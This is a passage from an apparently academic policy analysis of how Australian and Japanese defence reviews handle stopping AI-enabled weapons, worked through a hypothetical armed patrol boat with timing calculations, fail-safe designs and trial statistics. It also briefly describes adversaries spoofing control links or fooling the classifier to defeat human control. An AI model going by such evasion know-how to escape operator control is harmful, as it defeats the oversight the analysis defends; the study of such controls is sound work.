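Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for Defence when Devitt and Copeland wrote, but it gained one in March 2026, when Defence published its Policy Settings. The Australian Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence* page presents them as the department's approach. They apply to AI from research to decommissioning in the department, the Australian Defence Force and the Australian Submarine Agency, including software and vehicles that an Article 36 review would not cover. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, uses its own framework.

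The policy has three requirements: obey the law, follow five principles and apply controls in proportion to risk. It does not mention disengaging, deactivating, overriding, aborting or switching off. Three passages come nearest:

| Passage, in paraphrase | Why it could imply a stop function | How a project could comply without one |
|---|---|---|
| AI must perform reliably, with provisions for the risk of failure. | Switching off a faulty system is an obvious provision. | A second sensor takes over. |
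| Designers must make it possible to detect, correct and mitigate unintended bias and unintentional harm that they could reasonably anticipate. | An operator who sees a child near the target can prevent the harm by turning the drone away. | The drone carries a smaller warhead, and engineers correct errors between flights. |
| An appropriate "control model" must describe how humans control the system throughout its operations. | "Throughout" includes the time after launch. | The operator sets the area and the time limit, and these apply until the flight ends. |

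The second passage is the best basis for demanding a stop function. It applies to the machine's design, is mandatory and, unlike measure J, covers unintentional harm from a drone that is working as intended. But it imposes a general duty that may imply a design requirement without setting one, because stopping is only one way to mitigate harm.

The third passage requires an "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability to ensure that the control model is appropriate, and to document and accept the risks, limitations and controls. When the capability passes to another officer, for instance when it enters service, the first officer must explain them to the second. The Method's risk matrix has no such step. If an attack drone lacks an abort command and somebody records this as a limitation, a named official has to accept it.

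Whether this amounts to a review criterion depends on who the official is. The Australian Department of Defence gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples. A capability manager may be much more senior than the project team and willing to send a design back, but a design authority may be judging work they helped approve.

The Policy Settings do not mention the Method, even in the list of related documents. The department has neither adopted nor withdrawn it. A team can still use the Method's checklist to prepare for the Accountable Officer's decision, and the policy could fill the blank that the draft LEAPP leaves for a Defence ethics framework. But the policy would still give the contractor no rule on stopping.

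The government's general policy on AI does not supply one either. Its first version, which took effect in September 2024, did not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence agencies, as InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported. The second version, the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), took effect on 15 December 2025 and also has exceptions. Defence describes its own principles as "informed by and aligned with" the 2024 policy, a weaker commitment than being subject to it.

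Australia confirmed in its 2025 submission to the UN that it has endorsed the Political Declaration. The Department of Defence writes that the Policy Settings implement Australia's commitments under the declaration. Those commitments include measure J, which gives two examples of stopping a system. The department restated the measure in broader language about failure, harm and control, as Japan's Ministry of Defense did in B-6, and dropped the examples.

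Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, write that the policy reads more like "a statement of intent". That seems fair when it comes to stopping AI, since nearly everything depends on what officials later decide is appropriate. The department has tasked its Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre with developing ways to monitor and assure compliance, so the centre could still issue more exact rules.

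### Whether many layers are enough

Supporters of layered control can argue that a named stop requirement would add little. A weapon already has to satisfy designers, testers, lawyers, trainers and commanders, and any of them can insist on an abort command where one is needed, or choose a better control. Sanders points out that weighing military advantage against civilian harm isn't a mathematical calculation and that the answer changes with time and place. Controls set during programming or deployment could keep an autonomous weapon out of strikes where it cannot assess these factors adequately. Keeping the weapon out of a crowded town protects people there more dependably than a stop button that an operator might press too late.

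Most of the layers apply before launch, but the duty to cancel an attack arises from what people learn during it. Planners can reduce the chance of a surprise by shortening the flight or choosing an empty area. If a surprise happens anyway, only a function built into the machine will help. Decisions at earlier stages also limit what people can do later. For example, a commander can tighten the time limit on the morning of a mission but can't add a radio that the engineers left out years earlier.

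Sanders sees a risk that accountability becomes diffuse, with everyone assuming that legal compliance is somebody else's responsibility. This could happen with the circling drone. The engineers leave out the abort command because the specification doesn't include one. The lawyers approve the drone for short flights over open water. The testers confirm it meets the specification. Years later a commander needs it over a port, and her staff extend the flight time because they assume the lawyers considered the danger. Each group acts defensibly, but nobody has to decide whether the drone should be able to turn back.

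Defence's Accountable Officer partly solves this problem, because one official is accountable at each point in the drone's life. But that official only has to accept the limitations that somebody has noticed, and the officer who inherits the drone may not know that the lawyers approved it because of its short flight time. Buying weapons from allies could make the problem worse. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic warn in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that joint development under AUKUS, Australia's defence partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, complicates the division of responsibility between countries. The engineers who chose the radio might work for a foreign company under another country's rules.

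Australia's political promises also leave open whether people must be able to stop a weapon after launch. Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the UN Security Council that decisions of life and death "must never be delegated to machines" (quoted in Byrne 2026, *Red Lines & AI Warfare*). Byrne wants new law on autonomous weapons and writes that the government is resisting it. A commander's decision to launch the circling drone could satisfy both Wong's promise and Japan's rule on human involvement, even if nobody can recall the drone.

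The argument for layered controls is a good reason not to require the same abort command on every weapon, but it does not explain why no layer covers whether an attack can be broken off. Officers already have to explain the control model to one another at each handover. Defence could require that model to include how someone can break off an attack and, if nobody can, who accepted that.

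## One armed vessel taken through both procedures

Suppose a navy orders an uncrewed patrol boat with a gun. The boat and its figures below are hypothetical. An operator ashore authorises the gun in advance to fire at fast attack craft inside a marked stretch of water for the next four hours. The boat's AI classifies each contact that the radar and camera pick up. When it classifies one as an attack craft, it cues the gun, which turns, tracks the contact and fires six seconds later. The operator can see the camera picture and has a stop button. One night the AI mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft.

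### Nine seconds to stop a gun that fires in six

The operator takes 2 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 5 to decide what to do. The link takes half a second to carry the picture ashore and half a second to carry the order back. The gun takes 1 second to respond.

stopping time = noticing + link + decision + weapon response = 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 9 seconds

| Seconds after the AI cues the gun | Event |
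|---|---|
| 0.5 | The picture reaches the operator. |
| 2.5 | She notices that the contact looks wrong. |
| 6 | The gun fires. |
| 7.5 | She presses the stop button. |
| 8 | The order reaches the boat. |
| 9 | The gun stops. |

The command comes three seconds too late. At 200 rounds a minute, the gun has already fired about ten rounds, so stopping it then does little to protect the people on the fishing boat. To prevent the first shot, the operator would have to press the button within 4.5 seconds of the cue. She sees nothing for the first half second, which leaves 4 seconds for a response that takes her 7.

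Neither the Japanese Guideline nor the Australian Method supplies measured times for these steps, so a real project would have to measure its own, and should include slow operators as well as average ones. Gaetjens and colleagues imagine two operators doing the same exercise, one alert and one tired from overtime. The software classifies the tired operator as overloaded, shortens the on-screen notices and starts allocating vehicles itself. Busy with an intricate task, the operator sees the poor allocations too late to fix them. Someone in that state might need 4 seconds to notice a wrong cue and 7 to decide, which brings the total to 13 seconds. The link can also get slower, since a system with many components has more places for data to lag.

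### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to make the gun wait longer. A delay of 15 seconds gives even the tired operator time to stop it, and works for any mistake she can see, even if the AI doesn't recognise its own error. Gaetjens and colleagues advise developers to consider whether the fastest or most accurate algorithm is always the best help to a decision-maker, which is a reasonable argument for a slower gun. But the delay also lets real attackers get closer. A boat doing 40 knots covers about 20 metres a second. If the patrol boat first cues its gun when an attacker is 500 metres away, it fires at about 375 metres with a six-second delay and at about 190 metres with a 15-second one. That may be too close if the attacker is packed with explosives. In open water, with a cue at three kilometres, the extra nine seconds matter much less.

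The boat could also hold fire automatically when the AI receives unfamiliar input. This takes a fraction of a second and works even if the operator is looking elsewhere. EQUI(NE2), one of the tools that Japan's Ministry of Defense lists for checking reliability, gives each prediction an outlier score and a confidence score. A developer could set the gun to lock whenever the outlier score passes a threshold.

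Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose the boat meets 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are of kinds missing from the training data. A threshold that catches 18 of the 20 might also flag 5% of the 980 familiar contacts, or 49. Only about a quarter of the 67 warnings would then be justified, and the operator may start clearing them without looking. An enemy could also exploit the hold. Devitt and colleagues warn of imagery and interference aimed at the classifier instead of the operator. An attacker who bolts odd panels to his boat might make it unfamiliar enough to lock the gun.

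The third remedy is to hold fire by default when the link fails. The shore station sends a short coded signal every half second, and the boat starts locking the gun if none arrives for 1.5 seconds. This preserves the operator's control, because the gun cannot keep using an authorisation she can no longer withdraw. This time limit has to be well below the firing delay. If the boat waited ten seconds before treating the link as lost, a gun with a six-second delay could receive a cue and fire before it was locked.

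A navy that expects heavy jamming may reject this default. The signal also needs protection against imitation, because somebody who could imitate the shore station could keep the gun live after the operator had lost control of it. Devitt and colleagues cite an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that, by their account, Iran took over and landed.

Gaetjens and colleagues describe an American component, left out of the final Allied IMPACT system, that would let vehicles work out among themselves how to reach their goals after losing contact. Armed boats with this component could continue an attack that nobody was able to stop. However, one boat could also use the same radios to pass a stop order to another.

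The remedies cover different failures, and a project can combine them:

| Failure | Longer delay | Hold on unfamiliar input | Hold on lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misreads a fishing boat while the operator is watching. | Helps | Helps only if the boat looks unusual | No help |
| The AI meets a kind of vessel missing from its training data while the operator is busy. | Little help | Usually helps | No help |
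| The AI misreads a fishing boat while an enemy jams the link. | No help | Helps only if the boat looks unusual | Helps |
| The AI confidently misreads an ordinary fishing boat while the operator is busy. | Little help | No help | No help |

None of the three reliably prevents the last failure. The navy could require fresh approval for every shot, or keep the boat out of waters where people fish.

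### A requirement that a trial can check

A stop requirement for this boat could read as follows:

After the AI cues the gun, the gun must wait 15 seconds before firing. If the operator presses stop or the boat loses the link in the first 12 of those seconds, the gun must not fire. It must lock, turn away from other craft and report its state as soon as it can. Until a person authorises firing again, the gun must stay locked and turned away, and the boat must keep clear of traffic. The design passes if the gun meets these conditions in all 299 trials with stop orders and all 299 with lost links, and if crews press stop in time in all 59 surprise trials.

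The 12-second limit allows for delays in the equipment. If the link fails at 12 seconds, the boat detects the loss at 13.5 seconds and the gun locks at 14.5. An order to stop in the last three seconds may come too late. Every weapon has a point after which it can't be stopped, and the operator's screen should show when that point is approaching.

The third sentence sets the safe end state, which designers can easily get wrong. If the stop button cut all power, the boat would drift unlit through a shipping lane. If it only froze the gun, the barrel would stay pointed at the fishing boat. If the AI could cue the gun again, it would probably repeat its mistake about the fishing boat a few seconds later.

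The report should come from a sensor on the lock itself, so that an operator who has just pressed stop does not have to work out which of two screens is right. In the 2018 exercise with Allied IMPACT, the module that briefs operators described a weapons engagement that the weapons-authority tool did not appear to have approved.

For the machine trials, engineers take the boat to a range and connect a recorder to the firing circuit in place of live ammunition. They feed the AI false contacts, and at the 12-second mark a device either sends a stop order or cuts the link. The recorder shows whether the gun would have fired. They repeat this in darkness and rough seas, with a weak signal, and with the AI's computer overloaded or frozen, in case the lock runs on the same hardware. After each trial, the engineers check where the gun is pointing, whether the boat is still steering, and whether a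 second cue can unlock the gun.

The number 299 comes from a short calculation. If the gun failed to stop once in every 100 attempts, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

If a design passes every trial, the navy can be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 100 fails, provided real conditions resemble those on the range. If one trial fails, the engineers have to fix the fault and start again. For the same confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, the navy would need 2,995 trials.

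In the crew trials, operators work normal four-hour watches with ordinary traffic on the screen, and instructors insert a wrong cue without warning. These trials are slow, so the pass mark is lower. If operators catch the wrong cue in all 59 trials, the navy can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20. Even a rate near one in 20 is high for a gun near civilians, so the boat would also need limits on where it may go.

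Devitt and colleagues explain that engineers cannot list every condition an AI system may meet and the correct response to each. A stop function is easier to test because the correct response is the same for every contact. However, the test results can go out of date. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that updating one module often breaks its connections with the rest of the system, so the navy should repeat the machine trials after each update.

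### Through the Japanese reviews

If nobody had written this requirement, the boat would still have its stop button and six-second delay, but it would not hold fire when it received unfamiliar input or lost its link. Its team could truthfully tell any reviewer that the operator can stop the gun at any time during the patrol.

In Japan the boat undergoes both kinds of review because its AI cues a gun. Reviewers may ask the technical questions (numbered B) at any of the four technical reviews. The table lists each question under the review where it would be most useful.

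| Review | Question that could expose the gap | Answer that would let the boat through | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and policy, A-1 | Does the concept allow for precautions up to the execution of the attack? | The operator authorises fire only in waters closed to civilians. | An account, second by second, of what happens if a fishing boat strays in |
| Legal and policy, A-2 | Does human judgement have a place in the process? | The operator authorises the gun before every patrol. | How long an authorisation lasts, and what could change in that time |
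| Before the project starts, B-1 | Has the team defined the roles of the operator and the AI? | The AI classifies contacts, and the operator supervises it. | What she can still change after the AI cues the gun |
| Before design approval, B-1 | Does the design allow control at the right time? | She has a stop button throughout the patrol. | The firing delay, set against the time each step of a stop takes |
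| Before design approval, B-6 | Has the team designed a safety mechanism? | Radar and camera must agree before the gun fires. | What the gun does if both are wrong, or if the link fails |
| Before testing, B-5 | Will the team test reliability with a variety of metrics? | Yes, including latency: the AI classifies a contact in 0.2 seconds. | A plan to time the whole chain from a wrong cue to a locked gun |
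| Before operation, B-2 | Can operators become proficient with the system? | Every operator passed the course. | Results of surprise trials with tired and busy crews |

The team's answers are all true, but a reviewer can discover that the stop button works too late only by asking for times and adding them up. An experienced naval officer might do this unprompted, but a machine learning specialist might not think to ask how fast a gun turns.

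The legal and policy review takes place before there is a design whose timing can be measured. A careful lawyer could still ask for the concept to include a limit, such as a minimum time between cue and shot, and have the technical reviewers check it later.

The latency figure is the most misleading answer in the table. Japan's Ministry of Defense, which takes its example metrics from American guidance, explains latency as processing speed. The 0.2 seconds covers only the AI model, but the operator needs to know how long it takes to stop the gun. Faster classification does not give her more time, because the six seconds start with the cue.

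The answer about training has a similar weakness. For B-2, the ministry suggests a nine-question test of how much people trust a system, with statements such as "I understand the system's limitations." Operators might agree with all nine statements and still press the button at 7.5 seconds. If the team knew about the gap, it could at least teach operators that the button is useless after 4.5 seconds.

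Lengthening the delay may only require changing a software timer, even late in the project. But a lock that works when the AI's computer freezes requires new wiring, so the team needs to know about it before design approval.

### Through the Australian tools

An Australian team would fill in the Method's checklist and risk matrix itself, and its contractor might write the formal plan (the LEAPP). The Method does not name an outside assessor, so the careful reviewer here is a colleague or an adviser the team has invited.

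| Tool | Question that could expose the gap | Answer that would let the boat through | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, context | In what military context will people use the AI? | It protects a port, much as automatic guns protect a ship. | Distances and speeds that show why the gun must fire within six seconds |
| Checklist, decisions | What types of decision does the AI support? | A single decision to use a weapon against a hostile craft. | A list of the decisions that remain after the operator authorises the gun |
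| Checklist, operators | How does the AI work with human operators? | The operator sees the camera picture and has a stop button. | The time from a wrong cue to a locked gun |
| Checklist, testing | Which tests reduce the risk? | The AI classifies 97% of test images correctly. | Trials of what happens with the other 3% |
| Risk matrix | Which ethical issue does this activity address? | Misidentification, which the team will reduce with more pictures of fishing boats. | A separate row for stopping too late, with a name and a date |
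| LEAPP | At which milestones do tests compare the equipment with what operators can do? | At the final design review, with tests of the screen layout. | Operators' measured times, before the contractor fixes the firing delay |

The answer about context is hard to challenge because the Method's own examples support it. Devitt and colleagues list autonomous weapons under "force application" and close-in weapon systems, the last defence against incoming missiles, under "force protection". Nobody expects to interrupt a gun that is shooting at a missile. A team that puts its patrol boat in the same category may assume the same of slower targets, some of which are civilian boats. The reviewer should ask how far away attackers come into view and how much time that leaves to interrupt the gun. If the distance is three kilometres, the comparison with missile defence fails because there is time to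 intervene.

The question about decisions can also lead a team to overlook decisions made after the gun is authorised. The Method's list of decision types separates once-off decisions, such as deploying a weapon against a hostile asset, from sequences of decisions over time, such as missile guidance. If the team describes the boat's use of the gun as a once-off decision, the operator's part ends when she authorises it. But every new contact brings another decision about whether the authorisation should still apply. A reviewer could suggest that the team describe the patrol as a sequence, and then ask who makes each decision and how much time that person has.

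For this boat, the most useful part of the draft LEAPP is the requirement that the contractor identify milestones for testing whether the equipment fits the performance, skills and training of the people who will use it. Timing a stop is one such test. The contractor must also explain how it will manage subcontractors and fit their documents into its own. One company may make the radio, another the gun and a third the operator's screen, and each part can meet its own specification while the whole system takes nine seconds to stop. Unless the contractor makes somebody responsible for the total time, nobody may notice the delay until a trial at sea.

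Lawyers may catch the problem outside the Method. The gun makes the boat a weapon, so it needs an Article 36 review, and the lawyers could ask for the same timeline when they consider the duty to cancel an attack. If they approve the boat only for closed waters, the crew has to know why, because an operator who sees a stop button will assume it works in time unless somebody tells her otherwise. Participants in the Canberra workshop discussed the Boeing 737 Max, whose automated flight-control function contributed to crashes that killed hundreds of people. Devitt and colleagues write that operators and testing authorities did not know enough about the function.

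### A planning aid that only recommends targets

Suppose the same navy develops a headquarters program that searches drone and radar images and ranks possible targets. The program does not fire weapons. An officer chooses a target from the list and types its coordinates into a separate fire-control system.

In Japan, the project office could argue that the program is low-risk, which would let the office assess it alone. That argument becomes much weaker if the navy later connects the program to the fire-control system so that one click sends a target to a launcher, even though the AI model is the same. Anyone checking the classification should ask for a diagram of every connection, including the planned ones.

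Switching off such a program takes seconds, but its recommendations may already be in other people's orders. If it makes 40 recommendations an hour and staff discover a fault after three hours, the fault has affected up to 120. A stop requirement could give the program one minute after a shutdown order to stop making recommendations and mark all those from the current watch as withdrawn on every connected screen. In the safe end state, staff can carry on by hand. Testers could plant 120 recommendations, order a shutdown and count how many still look valid a minute later. Someone would need to phone anyone who had already copied coordinates into another system.

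In its self-assessment, the office has to ask whether it has designed measures against excessive reliance on the AI. Answering "An officer approves every target" would probably be enough, but the time officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one would be better evidence. If they accept 99 in 100 after a few seconds' thought, their approval is a weak check.

An invented scenario in the study by Gaetjens and colleagues shows how much advice from software can influence a commander. A ground vehicle finds toys and children's books in a building, and the software classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers nearby believe they are enemy fighters but aren't sure. The software gives no confidence rating, and the commander, who has little experience with such systems, assumes it is right and uses tear gas to clear the building. The people who run out are fighters,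 and they inflict casualties on the soldiers. The commander could have ignored the software at every point. A confidence rating might have made her more cautious, though the software could also have given a high rating to a wrong answer.

The Australian tools do not sort systems by destructive effect, so the planning aid gets the same checklist as the patrol boat. Devitt and colleagues list AI that supports targeting, including estimates of collateral damage, alongside autonomous weapons under force application. That makes it harder for a team to treat the program as office software. The matrix works the same way, and a useful row would cover recommendations that staff cannot withdraw. The Method does not define the threshold that determines whether the contractor must produce a LEAPP.

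The Australian team would still judge its own answers, as the Japanese office would, and it might not face an Article 36 review. But the Accountable Officer who must accept the program's risks under the 2026 policy could ask the team to shut the program down during an exercise and show which recommendations people are still using.
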